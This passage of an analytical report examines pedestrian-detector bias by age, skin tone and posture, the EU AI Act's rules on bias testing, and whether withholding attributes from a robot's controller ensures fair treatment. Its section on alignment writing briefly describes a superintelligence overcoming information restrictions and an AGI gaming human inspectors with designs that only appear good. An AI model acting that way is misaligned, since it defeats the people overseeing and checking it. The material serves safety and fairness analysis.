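The usual way to reconcile data minimisation with bias testing is to keep group labels in a separate test set. Engineers run the robot's software on the test pictures without the labels, then use the labels to calculate a miss rate for each group. The deployed robot never receives them. The AI Act's ban on categorisation by race does not prevent this, because it exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired biometric datasets.

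The conditions make such a test set awkward to maintain. Engineers would like to keep the same labelled pictures for years, because every update to the backbone can change the miss rates. But the fifth condition may require the company to delete the labels after it has fixed the first problem. The fourth condition, read strictly, prevents an outside auditor from seeing the labels, so the auditor might have to send testing software to the company and get back only the error rates.

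Separating the labels does not remove the cues to race in an embedding, and the company would need racial labels to erase those cues too. Article 4a covers correcting bias as well as detecting it, so it might allow the company to use racial labels for this if the aim were to stop the controller from discriminating. It would not cover labels collected only to protect the privacy of passers-by.

The street robot probably counts as machinery, which may complicate matters further. The amendment removed most of the AI Act's direct application to high-risk AI in machinery, and Article 4a is not among the few provisions that still apply. Read literally, this means the company could use Article 4a to test its pedestrian detector for racial bias only if the detector is not high-risk. Nothing in the recital explaining the extension suggests that lawmakers intended this. The European Commission has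 to add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028, and could clarify the position when it does so.

For systems outside the high-risk category, Article 4a of the AI Act permits testing for bias but expressly does not require it. A company could therefore comply with the Act without finding out whether its detector misses people in some groups more often than in others.

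## What pedestrian detection studies show

Academic researchers have run the kind of bias test that the AI Act leaves optional, mostly on detectors that anyone can download. These detectors miss children far more often than adults. The evidence for a gap by skin tone is much weaker than 2023 headlines suggested, because the best-known estimate of that gap fell almost to zero when the researchers revised their paper.

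### Measuring a disparity

Researchers start with street pictures in which annotators have already drawn a box around each pedestrian. They label each pedestrian by group, run the detector and compare miss rates across groups. The detector itself outputs only boxes, each with a confidence score.

The miss rate depends on how closely the detector's box has to match the true one. Researchers divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and usually count the pedestrian as found if the result is above 50%. Suppose a pedestrian is 50 cm wide and the detector draws a box of the right size 10 cm too far to the left. The boxes share 40 cm of a combined 60 cm, or 67%, so the pedestrian counts as found. If the researchers required 75%, the same box would count as a miss.

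The miss rate also depends on the confidence score a box needs to count as a detection. When Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) raised this threshold from 0 to 0.75 in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, the miss rate of one detector, ALFNet, rose from 7% to 61% on the same pedestrians. Miss rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Comparing groups within one study is safer, though the threshold can also change the size of the gaps between them.

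### Skin tone in 2019

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, tested detectors on BDD100K, a set of street images from New York and the San Francisco area. They grouped people as lighter-skinned (types 1 to 3) or darker-skinned (types 4 to 6) on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to predict how easily skin burns. Because annotators could not label small figures consistently, the main test included only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, which left 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people.

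The measure was average precision, which combines missed people and false alarms into a score out of 100. The table gives the average scores for eight general-purpose detectors.

| Overlap required | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.0 | 91.4 |
| 75% | 67.1 | 55.9 |
| Average over 50% to 95% | 59.2 | 54.6 |

At the usual requirement of 50% overlap, the gap almost disappears, and two of the eight detectors scored higher for darker-skinned people. The detectors found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people. An inaccurate box might make a controller leave the wrong amount of room, but it would still indicate that somebody was there.

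The sample was also too small to be conclusive. Wilson and colleagues calculated that a detector's score could be off by 17 points for darker-skinned people and 8 for lighter-skinned people. They would have needed about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people to confirm a 5-point gap. They were somewhat reassured to find the same pattern in the larger training set and under many training settings.

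Neither partial obstruction nor darkness explained the detection gap between lighter- and darker-skinned people. When Wilson and colleagues left out partly hidden people, the gap at 75% overlap remained (74.6 against 62.1). At night, the detector they tested scored higher for darker-skinned people, although only 15 of them appeared in the night pictures. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite the study for a 2.8% loss of precision on darker-skinned people in low light, but 2.8 points was that detector's gap across all the pictures.

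The training pictures contained about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned people as darker-skinned people, so errors on lighter-skinned people had more total influence on training. Tripling the weight of errors on darker-skinned people raised that group's average score from 51.8 to 53.9 and also raised the lighter-skinned group's, from 54.6 to 55.8. A company using this remedy would need skin-tone labels for its training pictures as well as its test pictures.

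### Age and gender in 2019

*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) compared 33 detection methods on the INRIA Person Dataset, a standard collection of pictures of people in towns. Brandão labelled everyone in the test pictures as a child or an adult and as male or female. The comparison covered 589 people who were close to the camera and not heavily obscured. Of these, 37% were female and 7% (about 41) were children.

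Of the 33 methods, 27 missed children at a higher rate than adults, including all of the best 24. The average gap was 4 percentage points, or 7 among the best 24. (The paper gives these as "0.04 percentage points" and 0.07, but they are differences between miss rates written as fractions.) Female pedestrians had a higher miss rate than male pedestrians with 24 of the 33 methods, but the average gap was 1 percentage point and not statistically significant.

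With 41 children, each child accounts for about 2.4 percentage points, so an average gap of 4 points amounts to fewer than two children. The significance test treated the methods as separate observations, but they all ran on the same pictures. The test therefore shows that many methods had trouble with these particular children, which is weaker evidence about children in general.

Brandão also points out that the study had a single annotator and that the pictures were not taken from cars. Later researchers objected that the study focused on older methods with hand-designed features, which deep networks have since replaced.

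The results also show why a company should not choose a detector only by the gap between its miss rates for children and adults. The most accurate method missed children almost twice as often as it missed adults, but it still found more children than the next-best method.

### Eight detectors on four datasets

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test on 8,311 pictures from four datasets: CityPersons, the day and night parts of EuroCity Persons, and BDD100K. Two annotators independently labelled age and gender, only for people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing hidden, and an arbitrator settled disagreements. The annotators' agreement was between 0.80 and 0.93 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

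The labeling produced 20,115 age labels and 16,070 gender labels. The 3,513 skin-tone labels already existed for BDD100K, and their totals (2,724 light and 789 dark) are the same as those in Wilson and colleagues' training set. The skin-tone results therefore cover only people who appear large in the picture.

The table gives the miss rates, in percent, from the revised version of the paper. The first four detectors find many kinds of object, and the other four are specialised for pedestrians.

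| Detector | Adults | Children | Male | Female | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.64 | 42.47 | 9.78 | 10.50 | 5.21 | 3.80 |
| RetinaNet | 14.36 | 44.33 | 10.72 | 12.59 | 8.33 | 4.44 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.24 | 26.06 | 3.80 | 4.13 | 5.91 | 3.30 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.12 | 26.57 | 3.87 | 4.16 | 5.21 | 3.04 |
| ALFNet | 36.62 | 53.47 | 30.86 | 32.90 | 42.55 | 43.98 |
| CSP | 37.74 | 50.42 | 33.49 | 35.25 | 61.38 | 64.77 |
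| MGAN | 33.58 | 46.53 | 29.76 | 30.97 | 52.94 | 54.88 |
| PRNet | 44.69 | 61.25 | 40.28 | 41.62 | 59.65 | 59.44 |
| Average | 23.75 | 43.89 | 20.32 | 21.52 | 30.15 | 29.71 |

On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults. The paper says the proportion is "20.14% higher" for children, but the difference is 20.14 percentage points, which means the detectors missed children 85% more often. Every detector had a significant gap, as did 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. This is strong evidence even though only 591 of the labelled people were children.

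More accurate detectors did not have smaller age gaps. Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN missed the fewest people overall, but they missed children about five times as often as adults, a gap of about 21 points. The gaps for the four pedestrian detectors were 13 to 17 points.

The average gap between the miss rates for children and adults was 22.45 percentage points by day and 25.48 at night, yet the pooled gap was only 20.14. The detectors do worse at night, and only 12% of the children were in night pictures, compared with about a quarter of the adults. Night pictures therefore raise the adults' pooled miss rate more than the children's. Li and colleagues conclude that darkness amplifies the bias against children. The gap does widen at night in percentage points, but it narrows in relative terms, since the detectors missed children 2.2 times as often as adults by day and 1.7 times as often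 at night.

The average gender difference in miss rate, 1.19 percentage points, was not significant. The difference was 0.09 points by day, but at night the detectors missed 36.57% of female pedestrians and 33.20% of male ones. All eight detectors had a higher miss rate for female pedestrians at night, and the difference was significant for six. Most of the night pictures came from a single dataset, so the test would be worth repeating on other datasets.

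Rain barely changed the age gap, which was 21.57 points in wet weather and 21.28 otherwise. But every wet-weather miss rate for children is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that the test included only 20 children.

### The skin-tone figure that changed

The first version of Li and colleagues' paper, from August 2023, reported a detection gap of 19.67 points for children and 7.52 points for people with dark skin. A King's College London press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), helped spread both numbers. The 2024 version puts the age gap at 20.14 points and the skin-tone gap at 0.44 points, with light-skinned people missed slightly more often.

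Both versions break down the results by weather, so a comparison of the miss rates in dry conditions shows where the change came from.

| Detector | First version, light / dark | Revised version, light / dark |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 6.50 / 33.68% | 4.19 / 3.47% |
| RetinaNet | 8.77 / 33.16% | 6.56 / 3.81% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.74 / 2.95% | 4.59 / 2.60% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.04 / 2.78% | 3.93 / 2.60% |
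| ALFNet | 34.66 / 36.98% | 34.90 / 36.92% |
| CSP | 52.90 / 57.12% | 53.05 / 57.02% |
| MGAN | 44.48 / 47.92% | 44.68 / 47.83% |
| PRNet | 51.59 / 52.95% | 51.99 / 52.86% |
| Average | 26.08 / 33.44% | 25.49 / 25.89% |

Almost the entire change comes from YOLOX and RetinaNet. Their miss rates for dark-skinned people fell by about 30 points, while the other six detectors' results barely changed. The cause isn't clear from the tables. A fault in the original run seems more likely than a lower confidence threshold, which would reduce misses but would not easily explain such a large drop for one group and only about 2 points for the other.

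In the revised results, the detectors missed 47.17% of light-skinned people and 44.01% of dark-skinned people at night. The revised results do not support the press release's statements that the skin-tone bias grew in low light or that the lack of dark-skinned people in training pictures was a major cause of the disparities.

The average gap of 0.44 points combines opposite results. On average, the four general detectors missed light-skinned people more often, by 2.5 points, and the four pedestrian detectors missed dark-skinned people more often, by 1.6 points. Only three of the individual gaps were statistically significant, all in general detectors that did worse on light-skinned people.

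By contrast, *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) found that DETR, a general detector, was more confident about people with lighter skin and, in good light, more likely to detect them. It tested DETR on FACET, a collection of photographs labelled using the Monk skin-tone scale, with 1,000 random images for each tone to avoid favouring the common ones. Lower confidence can lead a detector to miss people if an engineer sets a high confidence threshold. The evidence on skin tone is mixed, and the result may depend on the detector and the images.

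### Size and posture

Detectors are bad at finding small figures, and children are small. *The Adaptability and Challenges of Autonomous Vehicles to Pedestrians in Urban China* (2020) gives the best results on the Caltech benchmark as of October 2019. The lowest miss rate was almost 0% for nearby pedestrians, 23% for those between 30 and 80 pixels tall, and 60% for more distant ones. Size alone could produce a 20-point gap between the miss rates for children and adults.

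Li and colleagues showed that children and undetected pedestrians both tend to have small bounding boxes, but they did not compare children with adults who appear the same size in the image. A 1.2-metre child 10 metres away appears as tall as a 1.8-metre adult 15 metres away. If a detector missed both equally often, size would explain the detection gap between children and adults. If it missed the child more often, the cause might be posture, body shape or the scarcity of children in the training data.

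This would help engineers decide what to fix, but it would not make the gap harmless. A robot 10 metres from a child has the same distance to stop as one 10 metres from an adult, so a detector that struggles with small figures puts the child at greater risk.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues did control for size, but they studied posture instead of age. They tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, all more than 60 pixels tall. A program worked out each person's posture from the positions of 17 joints, which annotators had already marked. With a confidence threshold of 0.25, the average gaps were as follows:

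- The detectors missed people with straight legs close together 6.8 points more often than people with their legs apart or a knee bent.
- They missed people with straight arms 4.9 points more often than people with a bent elbow.
- They missed people seen from the side 6.3 points more often than people seen from behind, and 3.0 points more often than people facing the camera.
- A hidden hip, knee or ankle raised the miss rate by 21.1 points on average, compared with 12.2 for joints of the arm and shoulder and 4.7 for points on the head.

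The gap for side views is the most worrying, since people crossing in front of a vehicle usually appear from the side.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues then repeated the analysis using only people more than 110 pixels tall, about half the total. Every posture gap kept its direction, and the averages changed by between 0.11 and 1.42 points. They call the effect of size negligible. That is fair for the leg gap, which changed by 0.11 points, but less so for the gap between front and side views, where the change of 1.21 points is large compared with the original 3.0.

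Posture therefore affects detection even when people appear large. The dataset has no age labels, so it is unclear whether posture contributes to the age gap. Brandão suggested that children might be harder to detect because they run, bend down and sit in more varied ways. However, bent knees and elbows made people easier to detect in this study, so an active child might be easier to detect than an adult standing still.

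Further training can reduce one gap and increase another. After Khoshkdahan and colleagues trained a small version of YOLOv12, a general detector, on pedestrian pictures, its leg gap at a threshold of 0.75 fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points, but its gap between side and back views grew from 7.7 to 11.5 points.

### Evidence from whole vehicles

All these studies tested research detectors on single pictures. No independent researcher seems to have published miss rates by age or skin tone for the detector in a deployed robot or driverless car. Jie Zhang, one of the researchers, argues in the King's College London press release that commercial systems probably have the same biases because manufacturers usually build on the same open-source software. This is plausible, but manufacturers do not publish enough detail for anyone to check.

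A vehicle also has advantages that these tests leave out. Many vehicles carry lidar, and their cameras take many pictures of a pedestrian as the vehicle approaches. If misses were independent, a detector that missed a child in 44% of pictures would miss the child in ten pictures in a row only about 3 times in 10,000. The real figure would be higher, because a child who is hard to find in one picture will probably be wearing the same clothes, in the same light, in the next.

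The distance at which a vehicle first detects someone may therefore matter more than the miss rate. *Zeus* (2020) describes a student-built car, equipped with cameras and lidar, that won a university competition twice. In one test, the car did not detect a child-sized dummy until it was within 15 metres, a distance that a car travelling at 50 km/h covers in about 1.1 seconds. The paper attributes this to the dummy's size and position on the road. The car first detected another pedestrian from more than 40 metres away, but the two crossings had different layouts, so the comparison is only anecdotal evidence about the effect of size.

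The most direct evidence about a commercial service comes from internal documents at Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car division, which The Intercept obtained in 2023. Gizmodo's *Cruise Knew Its Robotaxis Struggled to Detect Children* (2023) reports that, according to the documents, the company knew its cars had trouble detecting children. One safety assessment warned that the cars "may not exercise additional care around children". Blue Mountain Eagle's *General Motors’ Cruise defends itself from recent allegations* covers the company's response. The press accounts give no miss rates to compare with the gaps in the academic studies.

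Detecting a pedestrian does not guarantee a safe response. In one Cruise test, the software recognised a child-sized dummy but the car still hit it at 28 miles per hour, according to The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children*. Miss rate measures only failures to detect, so this test would count as a success by that metric.

### What withholding age can and cannot change

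None of these detectors had to output a person's age or skin tone, yet they performed very differently for children and adults. This does not prove that their features encode age, because a detector that is bad at finding small figures will miss more children even if no probe can read age from its features. The academic tests also measured only the detectors' output, so they provide no evidence that a controller used demographic information.

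Restricting the controller's inputs cannot close a gap in detection. If the street robot passes 100 children and its detector misses 44 of them, the average in Li and colleagues' test, the controller receives records of only 56. Deleting age from those records may change how the robot treats those 56 children, but it does not help the robot detect the other 44.

Restricting information at the sensor could widen the detection gap between adults and children. If an engineer halves the camera's resolution to protect privacy, an adult who was 180 pixels tall shrinks to 90, and a child at the same distance shrinks from 120 pixels to 60. In the Caltech results, the child is now in the range where even the best detector missed 23% of people, while the adult is still outside it. A network trained for the lower resolution might do better, but the engineer would have to test it on children separately.

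That test requires age labels, because the overall miss rate would hide the gap between children and adults. In Li and colleagues' data, the overall rate works out at 24.3%, barely above the 23.75% for adults alone, because children make up only 3% of the people. If an update caused the detectors to miss every child, the overall rate would rise by only about 1.6 percentage points.

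## Does restricting inputs make a controller behave as intended?

Restricting a controller's inputs limits how it can treat the pedestrians its detector finds, but cannot help those the detector misses. Some writers on AI safety have proposed similar restrictions for much more capable systems. Whether such restrictions work depends on how much the controller can infer from the remaining inputs and whether the task needed the information that was removed.

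### The case for withholding information

If the perception module sends the controller exactly the same message for a child and an adult, the controller is equally likely to brake for both. This is true regardless of its training or objective, because its inputs do not distinguish the two.

Messages about two groups are rarely identical, but the more similar they are, the less differently the controller can treat the groups. Suppose the street robot's controller receives only one flag about each pedestrian, which perception sets for 30% of children and 25% of adults. The controller's braking rates for children and adults then can't differ by more than 5 percentage points, even if somebody trained it to discriminate. This limit loosens as the controller receives more information. With ten independent flags per person, each set at these rates, it could brake for everyone who has at least three,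 which would be 62% of children and 47% of adults.

Restricting a controller's inputs is easier to check than most other safeguards, because an engineer can read a list of seven named numbers in a minute. Most other safeguards depend on what the controller has learned, which is hard to check in a large network.

However, the guarantee only limits differences in treatment between groups, so a controller that ignores age may still drive into people.

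### Input restriction in writing on AI alignment

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed "stunting", which means limiting a system's intellectual faculties or its access to information. According to a chapter summary from IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, a system stunted too much is just another piece of simple software, while one stunted too little may overcome the restriction.

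Bostrom argued that a superintelligence given only facts about a narrow subject, such as peptide chemistry, might still infer a lot about the people who collected them, partly from what they left out. The street robot's interface could also reveal information through omissions. If the perception module left the height field blank only for pedestrians it classified as children, the controller could identify those pedestrians by the blank field. Bostrom concluded that relying on withholding information as the main check on a superintelligence would be imprudent, though some kinds of stunting might help as an extra safeguard during development.

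Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) makes a more favourable case for withholding information about people. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with broad, human-like abilities, and recommends more research on designs that do not model human preferences or behaviour. In its main example, an AGI designs a city's transit system and people inspect the design before building it. If the AGI knows nothing about human judgement, a design that looks good to the inspectors probably is good. If it has learned what people approve of, the design may look good only because it suits the inspectors. The essay compares the second case to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the material.

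The street robot could have a version of this problem. Engineers test collision avoidance with dummies, and a controller that receives full embeddings could learn to be careful around dummies but not children. If it received only position, velocity and size, a child-sized dummy would look much like a child, so the test would be better evidence of how the controller behaves on the street.

Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that bugs are more dangerous in a system that models people, because its mistakes can then depend on what it knows about them. A system that predicts people accurately is also close to one that manipulates them. But they acknowledge that many useful tasks involve people, and that even abstract puzzles contain a little information about whoever set them. The street robot, for example, can't avoid pedestrians without some model of how they move.

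### Incentives to respond to a variable

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) developed a way to tell from a diagram whether a system's objective could reward it for responding to a particular variable. The arrows in the diagram run from causes to effects. One node represents the system's decision and another its utility, the quantity it tries to maximise. Arrows into the decision show what the system observes.

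A policy responds to a variable if changing that variable, along with everything it affects, would change the decision in at least one situation. The variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. To check whether the diagram allows one, a designer takes two steps:

1. Delete the arrow into the decision from any observation that cannot help once the system has its other observations.
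2. Look for a path of arrows from the variable to the decision in what remains. A response incentive is possible if and only if there is one.

In one example, a university predicts new students' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which high school a student attends, and the high school affects the quality of their education, which determines their grade. Gender has no effect on grades in this example, so the first step deletes the arrow from gender to the prediction. The path from race through high school to the prediction remains, so the objective can reward the predictor for responding to race even though race is not an input. Removing high school from the inputs cuts this path.

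An engineer might instead add race to the inputs and see whether the predictions improve. In the original diagram they would not, because the school already provides all the useful information that race could add. The engineer would wrongly conclude that race had no influence. For the same reason, if adding an age field to the street robot's interface brought no improvement, that would not show that its controller ignores age.

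Removing the school from the predictor's inputs makes race useful, and the predictor would use race if it had access to it. Everitt and colleagues warn that unanticipated correlations can provide that access. The paper's predecessor, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), used similar diagrams to predict when a system infers a sensitive attribute from information about an applicant.

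In a diagram for the street robot, age would affect height, walking speed and the chance of running into the road. Removing height from the inputs cuts one path from age to the robot's decision, but the path through walking speed remains because the robot needs that input to avoid collisions. No practical set of input fields therefore rules out an incentive to respond to age.

This method requires the designer to know the causal relationships, and the diagram does not show how strong an incentive is. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) points out that work on these incentives had covered only one agent making one decision, while a street has many people reacting to one another. A response incentive is not always a fault. Everitt and colleagues note that designers may want a system to have an incentive to respond to its shutdown button.

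### Proxies and unlisted attributes

The most obvious objection to restricting inputs is that a controller may infer the withheld information from proxies. Without an age field, for example, it can often infer from height that a pedestrian is a child. Engineers can respond by probing the whole message and coarsening or removing whatever reveals the attribute. Xu and Ayday's method distinguishes what an interface states from what a reader can infer from it. A designer can guarantee that an interface has no age field, but can usually only measure how well particular attackers infer age from the other fields.

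The protection from restricting inputs can depend on the controller's abilities, even though it doesn't depend on its goals. If the vision module sends identical messages for children and adults, no controller can use them to tell the two apart. But if the messages differ in a way that today's probes miss, a more capable controller may find the difference. Engineers could estimate that difference reasonably well from data with seven numbers per pedestrian, but with a 768-number embedding they would have to rely mostly on probes.

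Another objection is that no list of harmful attributes will be complete. A designer who removes age, sex and race from an embedding may leave in pregnancy, a limp, or a headscarf that suggests someone's religion. This is a serious problem for concept erasure, which removes the attributes on a list. It is less serious for feature minimisation, which sends only the features on a list, so the vision module leaves out the headscarf even if no one thought of it.

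A short list of fields doesn't solve the problem completely. Walking speed can still suggest a limp, and the leakage theorem shows that a useful prediction of an uncertain outcome always reveals some attribute. Testing is limited too, since an engineer can only probe for attributes that somebody has named. But missing an attribute does less harm if the interface can carry little information about it.

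### Fairness through unawareness

"Fairness through unawareness" means trying to treat groups fairly by not telling a system which group each person belongs to. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues argued against relying on this in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), partly because other features often encode group membership. They proposed that a system should treat two people similarly if those people are similar for the purposes of the task. Judging that similarity may require knowing someone's group, because the same feature can mean different things in different groups.

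For example, suppose that 10% of the people waiting at the kerb with their backs to the road are children, and that 30% of the children but only 5% of the adults step out without warning. A controller that can't tell the children from the adults has to assign everyone the average risk of 7.5%. If it slows down only when the risk exceeds 10%, it won't slow down for any of them. Withholding age therefore makes the children less safe and doesn't change the risk to the adults.

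Researchers have found the same effect outside robotics. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, so a risk score that ignores sex overstates women's risk of reoffending. In *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues simulated college admissions using data on American students and found that a predictor that used race could admit students with better grades and also more Black students.

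How much withholding an attribute hurts a controller's performance depends on the attribute. A pedestrian's age affects how likely they are to act suddenly. Skin tone has no obvious bearing on what a step towards the road means, so withholding it should barely affect a street robot's performance. An engineer can check by running the controller with and without the attribute and comparing its errors for each group of pedestrians.

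### Children near the road

A careful driver slows down near children because they are more likely to run into the road. If designers want a controller to do the same, withholding pedestrians' ages from it can prevent that behaviour.

Cruise's internal warning that its cars might not take extra care around children suggests that the company regarded such care as part of safe driving. In 2023, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) was investigating broader allegations that Cruise's vehicles did not show appropriate caution around people in the roadway. That November, it asked Cruise for more information about how the vehicles behaved near pedestrians (*Information Request ID PE23018-02*, 2023).

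In a more recent case, a driverless Waymo car hit a 9-year-old who was crossing mid-block in Santa Monica, California, at about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the regulator's investigation, adds that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby.

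The Washington Times (2026) reports Waymo's account that the car detected the child and slowed from 17 to 6 mph before impact. Waymo also said that, according to its model, a human driver would have hit the child at 14 mph. That comparison concerns braking after the child appeared. NHTSA is also asking whether the car was cautious enough beforehand.

Waymo's figures suggest that a slightly slower approach could have made a large difference. If a car brakes equally hard over the same distance, the square of its speed falls by the same amount. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduced that square by 253 (17² − 6²), so a car approaching at just under 16 mph would have stopped before reaching the child. This is a rough estimate because it assumes constant braking and a child in the same place.

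An age field for this child would not have helped the car slow down earlier, because the SUV hid the child. The warning signs were the school, the time of day, the double-parked cars, the crossing guard and the other children. A map and a clock can supply the first two, and only the last involves anyone's age. A designer could therefore get much of the desired caution by sending the controller information about place and time instead of people.

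However, NHTSA lists young pedestrians among its reasons for expecting caution. Maps also won't help when a child is playing on an ordinary street at the weekend, because the controller then needs information about the person in front of it.

### A flag for unpredictable movement

Perception could send the controller a flag that means "may move unpredictably" instead of each pedestrian's age. It could set the flag based on age and on signs such as running, chasing a ball or looking at a phone. Xu and Ayday's household robots worked similarly when perception identified the target object and sent the planner only a region to search.

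Suppose 10% of pedestrians are children, and perception sets the flag for 70% of children and 10% of adults. Then 1,000 pedestrians include 70 flagged children and 90 flagged adults, so a flagged pedestrian has a 44% chance of being a child. The flag reveals much less about age than an age field would, and it also makes the controller careful around distracted adults.

The flag conceals less about age if perception also sends height. In the earlier height example, a short pedestrian was a child with probability 0.82. If height has no effect on the flag within each age group, that probability rises to 0.97 for a short pedestrian with a flag. The designer would need to remove or coarsen height for the flag to conceal much about age.

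The flag also moves part of the decision into the perception module. If the module's training data contains a shortcut, it might flag people because of their skin tone, and nothing in the controller would correct this. But because the flag has one stated meaning, engineers can test it against what people did. If flagged adults in one racial group step out much less often than flagged adults in another, the module is probably flagging the first group too readily.

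Designers can also limit how the controller uses the flag, for example by letting the flag only lower the robot's speed or increase the distance it leaves. To enforce this, software would calculate the controller's action with and without the flag and reject any change that raises the speed or reduces the distance. The rule would allow extra care around children but prevent the controller from using the flag to decide whose life to put at risk. German law forbids such a decision if it amounts to weighing lives by personal characteristics.

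### When one model both perceives and acts

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a command directly into movements. According to Gong and colleagues, they span the planning and policy modules that older robots keep separate. If one model also does the perception, an engineer has no list of fields to shorten. In the diagrams of Everitt and colleagues, the picture itself would be the only observation, so every visible trait that helps with the task could have a path to the decision.

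Designers have three main ways to restrict what such a model knows:

- They can restrict the picture at the sensor, but this affects everything the model does with it.
- They can put a bottleneck or an erasure step between two internal layers. If training continues, earlier layers may learn to encode the attribute in a form that passes through. Any connection that goes around the step will also carry the attribute past it.
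- They can divide the model and train the second part only on named fields. This restores an interface but loses whatever nobody thought to name, such as a ball rolling out between two parked cars. That kind of detail is one of the attractions of a combined model.

The outputs are easier to control. Even a very large model produces only a few numbers, such as speed and steering angle, and engineers can test and limit these without knowing how the model represents a pedestrian. Limits on use therefore matter more when a single model combines perception and control.

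### Limits on use

Limits on use let the controller receive an attribute but restrict how it uses that information. The table compares input restriction with four such measures: swap tests, which change an attribute and check that the action stays the same; invariance training, which penalises the controller when such a change alters its action; action limits, such as a maximum speed; and audits of how a system treats people in practice.

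| Failure | Input restriction | Swap tests | Invariance training | Action limits | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller uses a named attribute | Prevents it if no trace remains | Detect it in tested scenes | Reduces it | Stop only actions over the limit | Detect it with group labels |
| Controller uses a proxy | Only if the proxy goes too | Only if the test changes the proxy | Only if the training pairs change the proxy | Stop only actions over the limit | Detect it with group labels |
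| Controller uses an unlisted attribute | Often prevents it | No | No | Stop only actions over the limit | Only if someone thinks to check |
| Detector misses a person | No | No | No | General speed limits help | Detect it if someone records the miss |
| Someone reads the interface | Reveals less | No | No | No | Only with access records |

For the ideal result of a swap test, Everitt and colleagues use an established definition called counterfactual fairness:

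Pr(D_a′ = d | pa, a) = Pr(D = d | pa, a)

D is the controller's decision, d is any possible decision, pa is everything it observed, and a is the person's actual attribute. D_a′ is the decision it would have made if the attribute had been a′, with any resulting changes to the other inputs.

A test of whether a controller responds to a person's age is stricter if it also changes what age affects, such as height. The usual engineering test edits the face and clothes but keeps height fixed, so it will miss a controller that uses height as a proxy for age. Changing height as well will catch that controller, but may also flag one that sensibly leaves more room for a larger body, so both tests are worth running.

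Swap tests can also miss rare failures. If the controller responds to race in 1% of scenes, testing 300 randomly chosen scenes gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the edited pictures don't look real, the controller may be responding to signs of editing.

In invariance training, engineers train the controller on pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, such as race. If the controller would pass one person at 1.0 metres per second and an otherwise identical person of another race at 1.4, training adds a penalty proportional to the squared difference, 0.16. This discourages the controller from using race but leaves race in the embedding, where somebody else can read it. Applied to age, the same penalty could remove the extra care that designers want the controller to take near children.

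Limits on a controller's actions work whatever caused the dangerous action. A speed limit near schools protects even a child the detector misses. But a limit doesn't ensure equal treatment. A robot that must stay at least 0.8 metres from everyone could still leave 1.2 metres for one group and 0.9 for another.

Audits can find failures that designers didn't anticipate, as they did with Waymo's behaviour near school buses. In December 2025 Waymo announced a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles because they could pass a stopped bus with its red lights flashing, and said it had finished updating the software by mid-November. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the violations had occurred after the update. Schools had recorded many of the incidents, 19 in Austin and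 six in Atlanta.

According to NHTSA's description of the defect, the cars could pass a bus after slowing or stopping for it. This suggests they had detected the bus and then did the wrong thing. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Withholding the student's age from the controller would not have prevented this, and a swap test would not have revealed it if the car would have done the same with an adult crossing.
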